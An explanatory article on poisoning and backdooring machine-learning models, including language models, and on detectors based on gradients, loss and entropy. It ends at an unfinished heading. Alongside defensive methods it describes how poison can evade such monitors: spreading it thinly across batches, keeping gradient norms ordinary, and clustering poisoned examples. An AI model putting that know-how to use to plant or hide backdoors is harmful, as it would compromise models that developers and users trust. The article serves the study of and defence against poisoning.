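# Detecting training-data poisoning from gradients, confidence and output entropy, and why varied data causes false alarms

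## How training data is poisoned and what a monitor can observe

Data poisoning means altering a machine-learning model's training data to change what the trained model does. A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the function's outputs fit a large collection of examples, such as labelled photographs or hundreds of billions of words of web text. Someone who can change some of those examples can steer the parameters without access to the model. The poisoned model may make more mistakes, or it may have a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word or image.

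Some defences monitor gradient size, prediction confidence or output entropy, which training and use produce anyway. A monitor records the normal range of each measurement and raises an alarm when a new value falls outside it. This method needs no prior knowledge of the particular poison, but it is prone to false alarms because plenty of harmless data also falls outside the normal range.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. The attack targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms. In the best-known incident, in 2016, Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, in less than a day. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter.

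### What the attacker changes

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. Indiscriminate poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy. In an early example that NIST credits to Nelson and colleagues, attackers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on these messages learned to associate ordinary words with spam and blocked real mail. Targeted poisoning changes the output on only a few chosen inputs. For example, a street-sign classifier might label the stop sign at one particular junction as a speed limit sign but still classify other stop signs correctly.

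A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and shows only when the input contains a trigger. In 2017 Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and relabelled them as a class of their choosing. The resulting classifier assigned any image with the patch to that class. Researchers have also used much less conspicuous triggers, such as sunglasses in face recognition and a writing style in text.

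Indiscriminate poisoning usually shows up in ordinary performance metrics, as NIST points out, because it lowers accuracy by a large amount. A backdoored model can pass the same test because the test inputs don't contain the trigger, and a targeted attack affects too few inputs to noticeably change the average. More sensitive detection methods are therefore needed mainly for backdoor and targeted attacks.

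Attackers also differ in whether they falsify the labels. The simplest poison is a mislabelled example, such as a photograph of a stop sign labelled "speed limit". A clean-label poison carries a label that a human checker would approve. To make one, the attacker might alter the pixels in a photograph of a real speed-limit sign by amounts too small to see, until the network's internal representation of it lies close to that of the stop sign at the junction. Training then assigns that whole region of the internal space, including the stop sign, to "speed limit". Cinà and colleagues call this a feature collision. Clean-label poisons are also useful when the attacker can't control the labels. For instance, anyone can upload a malicious file to a shared malware database, but antivirus software labels it.

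Attackers create the more refined poisons by solving an optimisation problem that contains another one. The attacker looks for the change δ to the poisoned examples that maximises the model's loss on some validation data, L(V, θ\*), where θ\* is the parameters that training reaches by minimising its own loss on the clean and poisoned examples together. This takes a lot of computation because the attacker has to work out the result of training for each candidate δ. A fixed trigger pattern takes far less, but according to Cinà and colleagues it may be less effective and easier to detect.

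### Loss, gradient, confidence and entropy

Take a classifier that sorts street signs into stop, speed limit and give way. For each photograph its last layer computes one raw score per class: z₁, z₂ and z₃. The softmax function turns the raw scores into probabilities that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

Raw scores of 4.585, 0 and 0 give the probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), and raw scores of 0.288, 0 and 0 give (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Confidence is the probability of the most likely class, so it is 0.98 for the first photograph and 0.4 for the second. A language model does the same calculation at every position in a text, with one class for each token (a word or a piece of a word) in its vocabulary.

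During training, the loss measures how badly the model's probabilities fit an example's label. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the labelled class or, in a language model, to the token that comes next. For the probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and the label "stop", the loss is −ln 0.98 = 0.02. If an attacker has changed the label to "speed limit", the loss on the same photograph is −ln 0.01 = 4.61, more than two hundred times as large.

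The gradient is the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if one parameter increased and the others stayed fixed. A training step moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. The gradient norm is the length of the gradient vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, a model with two parameters and the gradient (0.3, −0.4) has a gradient norm of √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. Training software normally averages the gradients of a batch of examples before each step. One poisoned example in a batch of 1,024 therefore has a weight of only 1/1,024 in the average, and a monitor that records only the batch gradient may well miss it.

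Output entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

With natural logarithms, the three terms for (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) are 0.020, 0.046 and 0.046, which gives H = 0.112. For (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) they are 0.367, 0.361 and 0.361, which gives H = 1.089, close to the three-class maximum of ln 3 = 1.099. Entropy depends on the whole distribution, while confidence is only the largest probability, so (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same confidence but entropies of 0.69 and 1.04. Unlike the training loss and its gradient, entropy and confidence don't require labels, so a monitor can still compute them on unlabeled inputs once the model is in use.

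### Score, baseline, threshold, alarm

Detectors of this kind follow the same basic scheme. The monitor computes a score for each training example, training step or output, and compares that score with a baseline, which is the record of scores on data the operator takes to be normal. If the score lies beyond a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, and somebody has to decide whether to delete the item, inspect it or stop the run.

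Suppose an operator records the output entropy of 10,000 clean photographs, finds that 1% of them fall below 0.05, and sets the alarm threshold there. A photograph with H = 0.112 passes. One with the probabilities (0.998, 0.001, 0.001) has an entropy of 0.016 and sets off the alarm. This threshold will produce about one false alarm per hundred clean photographs, but only if future photographs resemble the original 10,000.

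The scheme also assumes that poisoned data differs from normal data in whatever quantity the monitor scores. This is a strong assumption. NIST cites a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that backdoors are indistinguishable from natural features of the data unless the defender makes further assumptions about the attack.

Evaluating a monitor requires counting both the poisoned examples it misses and the clean examples it flags. Suppose 100 of 1,000 training examples are poisoned, and the monitor flags 135 examples, 90 of them poisoned. Its true-positive rate, the share of poisoned examples it flags, is 90/100 = 90%. Its false-positive rate, the share of clean examples it flags, is 45/900 = 5%. Its precision, the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, is 90/135 = 67%. Precision depends on the base rate, the share of all examples that are poisoned (10% here), and falls sharply when poison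 is rare.

### Before, during and after training

Before training, a defender has only the text or images, their labels, and any records of where each item came from. The defender can search this data for outliers, or run it through another trained model and score the outputs, but cannot yet observe the model under attack. During training, the defender can compute the loss, predicted probabilities and gradient for each example and track how they change from step to step.

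After training, the defender can examine only the finished model and its outputs. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, list two signs of a trigger at this stage: unusually low entropy and a prediction that stays the same when the input is perturbed. The post-training defences reviewed in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) require white-box access (access to the model's internals) and a small set of clean data.

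Few parties have all of this. In federated training, for example, many participants train on their own data and send only parameter updates to a central server, which combines them without receiving the data.

| Party | Training data | Losses and gradients during training | Outputs of the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that trains its own model | Yes, often from outside sources | Yes | Yes, with probabilities |
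| Customer of a fine-tuning service | Its own examples only | At most a summary of the loss | Yes; probabilities if the service returns them |
| Server in federated training | No | One update per participant | Yes, with probabilities |
| User of a downloaded model | Usually not | No | Yes, with probabilities |
| User of a model over the internet | No | No | Text or labels, sometimes probabilities |

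Cinà and colleagues describe a case in which a customer supplies the data and pays a contractor to do all the training. If the contractor is the attacker, the attacker has the best view of the gradients, and the customer can do little more than test the finished model on held-out data.

More often, attackers have access only to the data. Language models acquire most of their abilities in pretraining, a long first stage of training on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that outsiders can add text to pretraining data through ordinary comment forms. Fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows, uses selected examples that are often written by outside contractors.

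### How much poison a language model needs

Earlier research on pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under that assumption they should be harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

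They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They used three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger (a short fixed string), then 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary. The backdoor was intended to make a model write normally until the trigger appears and then produce gibberish.

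To measure success, the researchers had the models continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the outputs, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase passed 200 by the end of training at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack's success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data.

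Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments that used less compute. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, using a trigger that switches the output from English to German. The attack's success tracked the number of poisoned examples across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

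When the researchers put many poisoned examples in the same batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suspect that a model has to take a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data for the attack to work, though they did not test this directly. If they are right, an attacker can spread poisoned examples thinly across batches without weakening the attack, which also makes them hardest to detect in gradients averaged over each batch.

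The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour. Anthropic's account of the project leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant hidden tool calls (commands to outside software) in a 4-billion-parameter model. The number of poisoned examples again determined the outcome, but no run with fewer than 750 produced the backdoor, and success became common only from about 1,000. It is also unclear when backdoors survive later training. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted during pretraining did not survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, but their paper cites work by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors planted by fine-tuning did survive it, particularly in larger models.

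Even so, a monitor of the 13-billion-parameter model would have to find about one poisoned token in every 620,000. Souly and colleagues caution that searching for anomalous inputs may produce false positives, because real-world data is full of anomalies. Near the boundary between failure and success in the *SilentCall* experiments, the overall training loss did not predict which runs would end up with a backdoor. A monitor therefore needs a finer-grained signal, and the gradients of individual examples are the obvious candidate.

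## The size and direction of poisoned gradients

How strongly a single example pulls on the model depends on the gap between the model's prediction and the example's label. The softmax function makes this exact. Let z be the raw scores, p the probabilities, and y a vector with a 1 for the labelled class and a 0 for every other class. If the label is class k, the loss is

L = −ln pₖ = −zₖ + ln Σ exp(zⱼ)

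and its derivative with respect to each raw score is

∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

The last layer of a network obtains z by multiplying a matrix of weights W by a vector of features h, the numbers that the earlier layers compute from the input. The derivative with respect to the weight Wᵢⱼ is (pᵢ − yᵢ)hⱼ, and the norm of all these derivatives together is a product:

‖∂L/∂W‖ = ‖p − y‖ × ‖h‖

With two classes, ‖p − y‖ equals √2 × (1 − pₖ). For features of norm 1, this gives the following values:

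| Probability of the given label | Loss | Last-layer gradient norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.014 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.27 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.40 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 1.41 |

When the model assigns an example's label a probability of 0.99, the example's gradient norm is 0.014. If an attacker flips the label, the norm rises 99-fold, to 1.40. The loss can grow without limit, but the norm levels off at √2. The earlier layers' gradients also depend on p − y, because backpropagation starts from p − y and works backwards through the network.

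The same calculation works for the street-sign classifier with three classes. The photograph with the probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has ‖p − y‖ = 0.024 if its label is "stop" and 1.39 if an attacker has changed the label to "speed limit". But the ambiguous photograph, with the probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), has ‖p − y‖ = 0.73 even with the correct label, and a correctly labelled stop sign that the model confidently mistakes for a speed limit sign also has 1.39. The gradient norm measures how much the model and the label disagree, so it can be large because the model is wrong. It also grows with the norm of the features, which varies between inputs for reasons unrelated to labels.

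The signal appears only after the model has learned something. An untrained classifier with ten classes gives each class a probability of about 0.1, so ‖p − y‖ is about 0.95 for every example, whether its label is right or wrong.

Clean-label poison can also produce large gradients. After a feature collision, for example, a trained model predicts "stop" for a photograph of a speed limit sign, so p − y is large even though the label is correct.

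### What averaging over a batch hides

Suppose a batch contains 255 clean examples with gradients of norm 0.0141, all pointing in the same direction, and one poisoned example with a gradient of norm 1.40 at right angles to them. The clean gradients add up to a length of 3.61, so by Pythagoras the sum of all 256 has a length of √(3.61² + 1.40²) = 3.87. A batch of 256 clean examples would give 3.62, so the poisoned example raises the batch gradient norm by only about 7%, even though its own gradient is 99 times as long as any other.

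How well averaging hides a poisoned gradient depends on the directions of the gradients in the batch. If the 255 clean gradients were also at right angles to one another, their average would be much smaller than if they were aligned, and the same poisoned example would multiply the batch norm by about six. If the clean gradients were aligned and the poisoned gradient pointed directly against them, the batch norm would fall by 39%, and a monitor that flags only unusually large values would miss it.

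Real batches also contain clean examples that the model gets wrong. Suppose 13 of the 256 clean examples (5%) have gradients of norm 1.40 at right angles to every other gradient, while the rest stay aligned. The sum then has a length of 6.11. Replacing one of the well-fitted examples with a poisoned one raises it to 6.26, an increase of 2.5%. Ordinary variation in the number of difficult examples per batch would hide this change, and harmless data can cause much bigger spikes.

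A per-batch monitor adds little computation because training already computes the batch gradient, and the monitor only has to record its norm. A per-example monitor can measure the full contrast between 0.014 and 1.40, but training software doesn't normally keep the separate gradients. Computing each one in full is slow, and storing them all isn't feasible for a large model, since each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters.

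One way around this is to use only the last layer. The product ‖p − y‖ × ‖h‖ requires only the model's prediction, the label and the features. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) uses a similar shortcut, the gradient with respect to the last layer's input. It cites earlier work showing that this gradient accounts for most of the variation in gradient norms. Computing the gradient takes only marginally more computation than the loss.

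Compressing gradients makes it practical to monitor more of the network. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) computes gradients for only the last four blocks of a language model. It randomly projects each layer's gradient onto a 32-by-32 matrix, then approximates that matrix with 64 numbers. Random projection approximately preserves the angles between gradients, so the compressed gradients can still show which examples push the model in similar directions. The method processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100 graphics processors. Per-example monitoring is therefore practical for fine-tuning data, at least as a separate pass over the dataset, but pretraining data is several orders of magnitude larger.

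### Comparing poisoned and clean gradients

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues appear to have been the first to propose, in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020), that poisoning produces gradients of unusual size and direction whatever the attacker's goal. They worked with FashionMNIST, which has 60,000 small greyscale training images of clothing in ten classes. They averaged the gradients of the clean and poisoned examples separately over each epoch (one pass through the training data). To compare sizes, they divided the norm of the poisoned average by the norm of the clean average. To compare directions, they used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors.

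In the first of three experiments, Hong and colleagues trained a linear model on 10,800 images to tell dresses from coats. They added 100 images of a dress with a coat superimposed, all labelled "dress", and varied how strongly the coat showed through. In the second, they further trained a neural network that had already learned all ten classes, using data that contained the same 100 poisoned images. In both experiments, the poisoned gradients were larger than the clean ones, and the cosine similarity between the two was below zero. These differences became clearer and steadier as the coat became more visible.

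The ratio was larger for the network that had already been trained, as expected from the formula for the last layer. A trained model assigns high probability to the correct labels of most clean examples, so their gradients are small, while new poisoned examples still produce large ones. Monitoring gradient norms should therefore work better during fine-tuning than early in pretraining.

In the third experiment, the researchers planted a backdoor in the trained network by stamping a white square in the top-left corner of 1% of the training images, labelling them "coat" and adding them to the training set. The poisoned gradients were again much larger at first, but the differences in size and direction faded as the network learned to associate the square with the label. Hong and colleagues report that both the ratio and the cosine similarity were close to zero by the end of the 20 epochs. Taken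 literally, a ratio near zero means the average poisoned gradient had become smaller than the average clean one.

The ratio of averages needs careful reading, however. As training approaches a minimum of the loss, the gradient averaged over the whole training set approaches zero. If the set has n_c clean examples with average gradient g_c and n_p poisoned examples with average gradient g_p, then

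n_c g_c + n_p g_p ≈ 0

The two averages must then point in opposite directions, and the ratio of their norms must be n_c/n_p. In later experiments with the linear model, Hong and colleagues added 4,320 poisoned examples to the 10,800 clean ones, so the ratio should be 10,800/4,320 = 2.5. They measured 2.527 for randomly flipped labels and 2.497 for a much more damaging attack. Any division of the training set into groups of these sizes would give the same ratio, even if both groups were clean. These two measurements are therefore weak evidence of whether each poisoned example has an unusually large gradient. A monitor has to compute the norms of individual gradients, because the norm of an average also depends on how much the gradients in it cancel out.

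### Clipping large gradients

A defender can limit the influence of large gradients without deciding which of them are poisoned. Hong and colleagues tested this with DP-SGD, a training method designed to protect privacy. It shortens each example's gradient g to a maximum length C, called the clipping norm:

g → g / max(1, ‖g‖/C)

After clipping, the method adds random noise. In the two-class example, a clipping threshold of C = 0.1 shrinks the flipped example's gradient from norm 1.40 to 0.1 and leaves the clean example's at 0.014. The flipped example then has about 7 times the influence of the clean one instead of 99 times. With C = 2, neither gradient changes. Clipping helps only when C is small enough to shrink the gradients of poisoned examples, but a C that small also slows the learning of difficult clean examples.

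The researchers measured damage as the relative accuracy drop, which is the accuracy lost to poisoning divided by the clean model's accuracy. For the linear model trained on 10,800 clean images and 4,320 with randomly flipped labels (40% of the clean number), ordinary training led to a drop of 0.028. Clipping gradients at 4.0 reduced the drop to 0.011, and adding noise did not reduce it further.

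Clipping failed against an attack designed by Steinhardt and colleagues. At a clipping norm of 2.0, it increased the relative accuracy drop to 0.217, compared with 0.178 for ordinary training. The poison was 3,970 copies of a single coat image and 350 copies of two dress images. The linear model learned these repeated images better than the real data, with training accuracy over 90% on the poison and below 80% on the clean examples. With random label flips, its accuracy was below 30% on the poison and over 80% on the clean examples. Clipping the largest gradients in the Steinhardt attack therefore probably shrank the gradients of many clean examples that might have corrected the model. Limiting each gradient also doesn't limit the total effect of thousands of identical ones.

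Clipping is also weak against targeted attacks that use several poisoned examples. When the attacker could insert only one, clipping at a norm of 0.1 cut the success rate from 46.58% to 9.33% for a linear model trained on shopping records. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the success rate fell from 50% to 21%, but the model lost nearly half of its accuracy. When the attacker could insert several poisoned examples into the shopping data, the success rate stayed above 94% at every clipping norm, although the attacker needed an average of 5.43 examples instead of 1.08.

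With a clipping norm of 4.0, stronger noise reduced the attacks' success rate on the same linear model to 7.14%, but it made the model much less accurate, with a relative accuracy drop of 0.748. Yang and colleagues found a milder trade-off in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. DP-SGD reduced the success rate of a targeted attack from 45% to 2%, but it also reduced test accuracy from 94.95% to 80.71%.

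### Poison that the model learns too quickly

The fading that Hong and colleagues saw in their backdoor experiment is the basis of a defence that looks for unusually small losses. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data with each of nine backdoor attacks and tracked the average loss on clean and poisoned examples. The loss on poisoned examples fell much faster for all nine attacks, and for six of them it was almost zero after two epochs.

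Li and colleagues explain that this happens because the backdoor is simple to learn. Clean photographs of a class differ in many ways, but nearly every backdoored example contains the same cue paired with the same label. They argue that an attacker can't easily avoid this, since a trigger that is hard to learn makes the attack weaker or requires more poisoned examples.

A poisoned example's gradient can be unusually large when the model first sees the example and unusually small once the model has learned it, because the gradient shrinks as the loss falls. If a trained two-class model initially gives the false label a probability of 0.01, the last-layer gradient norm is 1.40. Once the model has learned the trigger and gives the label a probability of 0.999, the norm is 0.0014. A clean but difficult example whose label stays at a probability of 0.7 has a norm of 0.42 throughout. The poisoned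 gradient starts out more than three times as large as the clean one and ends up 300 times smaller, and at some step in between the two are equal. A monitor that checks only for large values, or checks only once, can therefore miss the poisoned example. When training starts from scratch, the poisoned gradient may hardly stand out as large even at first, because an untrained model has large gradients on every example.

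Simply deleting low-loss examples doesn't work well. Li and colleagues give two reasons. First, some poisoned examples keep a high loss, and as few as 50 or 100 are enough for some attacks. Second, after about 20 epochs many clean examples have a low loss too. Their method therefore keeps the two groups apart artificially. During the first 20 of 100 epochs, it replaces the loss ℓ with

sign(ℓ − 0.5) × ℓ

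Training reduces an example's loss as usual while it is above 0.5, but below that the sign of the gradient flips and training pushes the loss back up. A loss of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.61 for the given label. Most clean examples stay around this level, but the model learns the trigger so strongly that the loss on backdoored examples still falls below it. The method then sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss and trains the model to unlearn them by increasing their loss, while the model continues to learn the rest.

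On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average success rate of ten backdoor attacks from 97.73% to 7.69%. It performed worst against an attack that combines features of existing classes, which still had a 29.81% success rate. It was also less effective when the trigger was another image blended into the photograph (16.23%). Li and colleagues suspect that blended triggers resemble natural patterns in clean images. The method always sets aside 1% of the data, even if none of it is poisoned, so on clean data every example it isolates is a false alarm. On clean CIFAR-10, applying the method reduced accuracy only slightly, from 89.12% to 88.41%.

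*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists several later refinements of this approach, including one that repeatedly redivides the data into clean and poisoned pools and another that gradually removes false positives from the isolated set.

Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, confirmed that most low-loss examples in a poisoned dataset are poisoned, but found that no fixed loss threshold cleanly separates poisoned examples from the rest. They score each example by C(1 − pₖ), where C is a constant. With two classes, this score is proportional to ‖p − y‖, so it ranks examples in the same order as the gradient norm at the raw scores. Their method trains a new model on the lowest-scoring half of the data, where the poison is more concentrated, and makes it unlearn the other half. Repeating this over several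 rounds produces a model that has learned the backdoor very well and little else. The scores of poisoned and clean examples are then far apart, and a threshold of C/2, which corresponds to pₖ = 1/2, separates most of them.

The remaining errors are concentrated in the attacker's chosen class. The final model is so biased towards this class that most clean examples of it also have low scores. Zhao and Wressnegger recover them with the model from the first round, which still recognises ordinary images. They report a worst-case attack success rate below 2% across six attacks. Most of these tests poisoned 10% of the training data, a much higher share than the 0.00016% that was enough to backdoor a 13-billion-parameter language model.

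How quickly a model learns poison also depends on which parameters are trained. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) compared fine-tuning a whole image model with fine-tuning only its last three layers, using data in which 20% of the examples in the attacker's class were poisoned. When only the last layers were trained, the 40% of examples with the lowest loss included many clean ones that the detector could not distinguish from the poison. Many organisations adapt pretrained models this way because it takes less computation.

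### Finding a direction that poisoned examples share

If poisoned examples are to change the model, their gradients have to add up. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, built a detector, SEVER, on this requirement. It first trains the model on all the data and computes every example's gradient gᵢ at the final parameters. It subtracts the average gradient ḡ and finds the direction v along which the remaining vectors vary most, known as the top singular vector. Each example then receives the score

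τᵢ = ((gᵢ − ḡ) · v)²

SEVER removes the examples with the highest scores, retrains the model and repeats the process.

Poisoned gradients can be easy to distinguish by direction even when their size looks normal. Suppose clean gradients vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 10,000 directions. Their norms will be close to √10,000 = 100, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Suppose also that 5% of the examples are poisoned, and that their gradients vary in the same way but are shifted by 10 in one shared direction. The typical norm of a poisoned gradient is √(10,000 + 100) = 100.5, which is well inside the normal range. But along the shared direction, the poisoned gradients are on average ten standard deviations from the clean ones. They also raise the variance in that direction from 1 to 5.75, which makes it stand out if there are enough examples to estimate the variance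 reliably.

Diakonikolas and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the variance of the clean gradients is at most σ² in every direction and a share ε of the data is poisoned, SEVER finds parameters at which the true gradient is close to zero, with an error proportional to σ√ε. The error does not depend on the number of parameters. The share of poison that simpler outlier-removal methods can tolerate shrinks towards zero as the number of parameters grows.

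Diakonikolas and colleagues tested SEVER on a spam filter trained on 4,137 emails from the energy company Enron. With 1% poison, the highest error rate across all the attacks was 7.34% for SEVER and 13.43% to 20.48% for the alternatives, compared with 3% without poison. The alternatives included removing the examples with the largest gradient norms and removing those farthest from the average gradient. On a drug-discovery dataset, the researchers designed poison to defeat the simpler filters. Those filters mostly removed good data, and most of them did worse than no filter. An attacker who knows that a defender ranks examples by gradient norm can evidently keep the norms of the poison ordinary.

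SEVER missed some of the poison at first. With 3% poison in the spam data, its error rate reached 13.53% for one attack. The model classified some poisoned emails correctly, and its loss function gave those emails gradients of exactly zero. After SEVER had removed the other poisoned emails, the model began to misclassify these, so their scores rose. A third round of removal brought the error rate down to at most 7.4% for the six attacks that had caused trouble. Some poisoned examples can therefore go undetected until others are removed, so one pass over the gradients may not be enough.

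SEVER also assumes that clean gradients have no strong common direction of their own. Diakonikolas and colleagues acknowledge that real datasets often have a few such directions. In a text collection, for example, documents in a minority language could produce many similar gradients that differ from the rest, and SEVER would give them high outlier scores.

### Removing isolated gradients

Some targeted attacks produce the opposite pattern, in which poisoned gradients resemble neither one another nor the gradients of clean data. Yang and colleagues studied gradient matching, an attack that makes small changes to correctly labelled images so that their gradients resemble the gradient the target image would have with the attacker's chosen label. Training on these images changes the parameters much as training on the mislabelled target would.

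Yang and colleagues found that when the model trains from scratch, such an attack depends on only a minority of the poisoned images. Of 500 poisoned images, 8% were enough for the attack to succeed, and the others had no effect without them. The gradients of these effective images start from different places because the original photographs differ, and they move towards the target's gradient along separate paths. After a few epochs, they are far from those of their own class and from one another. The effective images do not have the highest losses or the lowest confidence, and a filter that removed examples by either measure mostly discarded clean data.

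The defence, called EPIC, trains normally for a few epochs and then selects representative examples, or medoids, from each class. It assigns each example to the medoid with the most similar gradient. If a medoid has no other examples assigned to it, EPIC drops that medoid as isolated. The process repeats every few epochs.

For a network trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, the gradient-matching attack succeeded 45% of the time without a defence. EPIC with 10% of the data as medoids reduced this to 2.3%, while test accuracy fell from 94.95% to 92.50%. With 30% as medoids, the attack success rate was 0.7% and test accuracy was 87.05%. Using more medoids makes the search for isolated examples more aggressive, which presumably discards more of the unusual but clean images that the model needs.

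SEVER needs the poisoned gradients to share a direction, whereas EPIC needs them to be isolated. An attacker could evade EPIC by making the effective poisoned examples form a cluster. Yang and colleagues recognise this but expect it to take a lot of effort, since the attacker would have to control how the gradients change throughout training. For backdoors where all the poisoned examples share a trigger, clustering may take no extra effort. EPIC still reduced the success rate of the one backdoor attack in their tests from 78.54% to 11.55%, but the triggers in that attack don't appear in the training images.

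### Comparing gradients with those of a known behaviour

A defender can use either method without knowing what the attacker wants. A defender who has examples of the unwanted behaviour can also check whether the gradients of training data point in the same direction as the gradients of those examples. Reddy and colleagues tried this on models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code. They collected harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, computed their gradients, and scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by how closely their gradients matched those of the harmful answers.

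They report the results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one. Random scores would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.865 for a model from the Mistral family but only 0.604 for one from the Qwen family. If the scores in each group followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 1% of the secure examples would catch about 22% of the insecure ones for Mistral and 2.5% for Qwen. Gradient direction does carry information that the text doesn't show, since a harmful remark and insecure code have few words in common. But this threshold would miss most of the insecure examples, and insecure code made up half of the scored data.

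The experiment did not involve a hidden trigger, and the method can only score a dataset against a behaviour that someone has already thought of. *GradSentry* (2026) does not need the behaviour to be specified in advance, because it measures how widely each fine-tuning example's gradient spreads across different directions.

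## Filtering examples by the structure of their gradients

Two gradients with the same norm can be distributed very differently over a model's parameters. Several recent filters use this distribution, rather than the norm, to look for poisoned examples. Most of them also don't need a record of past data, because they compare the examples in a suspect dataset with one another.

For language models, the usual place to look is the output layer. As in a classifier, its gradient for a single token is p − y multiplied by the features h. For an answer of several tokens, these contributions add up:

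G = Σₜ (pₜ − yₜ)hₜᵀ

G has one row per vocabulary token and one column per feature. In Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, G has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 131 million entries for every training example. A filter has to reduce these entries to something it can compare.

### Clustering gradients in frequency space

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, introduced GraCeFul, which cleans a fine-tuning dataset before the model trains on it. They started from earlier evidence that models learn backdoors quickly because of a bias towards low frequencies. The method has five steps:

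1. Compute G separately for each training example.
2. Apply a two-dimensional discrete cosine transform, which rewrites G as a sum of cosine waves of different frequencies across its rows and columns. JPEG compression does the same to small blocks of an image.
3. Keep the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction. This leaves 1/64 of the entries, about 2 million numbers per example.
4. Reduce these to 32 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the examples differ most.
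5. Sort the examples into two groups by hierarchical clustering, using cosine similarity, and delete the smaller group.

The last step assumes that the attacker has poisoned only a small part of the data. With this assumption, the defender doesn't need any examples known to be clean.

It is less obvious why low frequencies should matter here, because the order of the features in a network's hidden layer is arbitrary, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike. Wu and colleagues tried other layers and clustering algorithms but did not test the method without the transform, so the transform may help mainly by compressing the gradients.

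They tested GraCeFul on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B with four question-answering datasets, each with 3,401 to 5,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. The triggers were four rare strings, a sentence about a 3D film, and a pair of words placed in separate parts of the prompt. Each poisoned answer was correct but ended with an invitation to click on a malicious link. The attacks on Llama succeeded 82% to 99% of the time without a defence and never succeeded after filtering.

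GraCeFul caught 98% to 100% of the poisoned examples in three of the datasets and 87% to 89% in the fourth, WebQA. About 40 of WebQA's 340 poisoned examples therefore stayed in the training data, evidently too few to plant the backdoor. The F1 scores that Wu and colleagues report, which combine the true-positive rate with precision, imply that the filter removed no clean examples. CUBE, an older method that clusters the model's internal representations instead of its gradients, caught all the poisoned examples in the same tests on Llama. But on FreebaseQA, with the rare strings as the trigger, its F1 score implies that it also removed about 35% of the clean examples.

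Filtering 5,000 examples took 40 minutes, compared with 252 minutes for training without a defence. Memory is a bigger obstacle. At four bytes per number, the low-frequency entries of 5,000 examples take up about 41 gigabytes, and the computing resources needed for hierarchical clustering can grow with the square of the number of examples.

### The spectral entropy of a gradient

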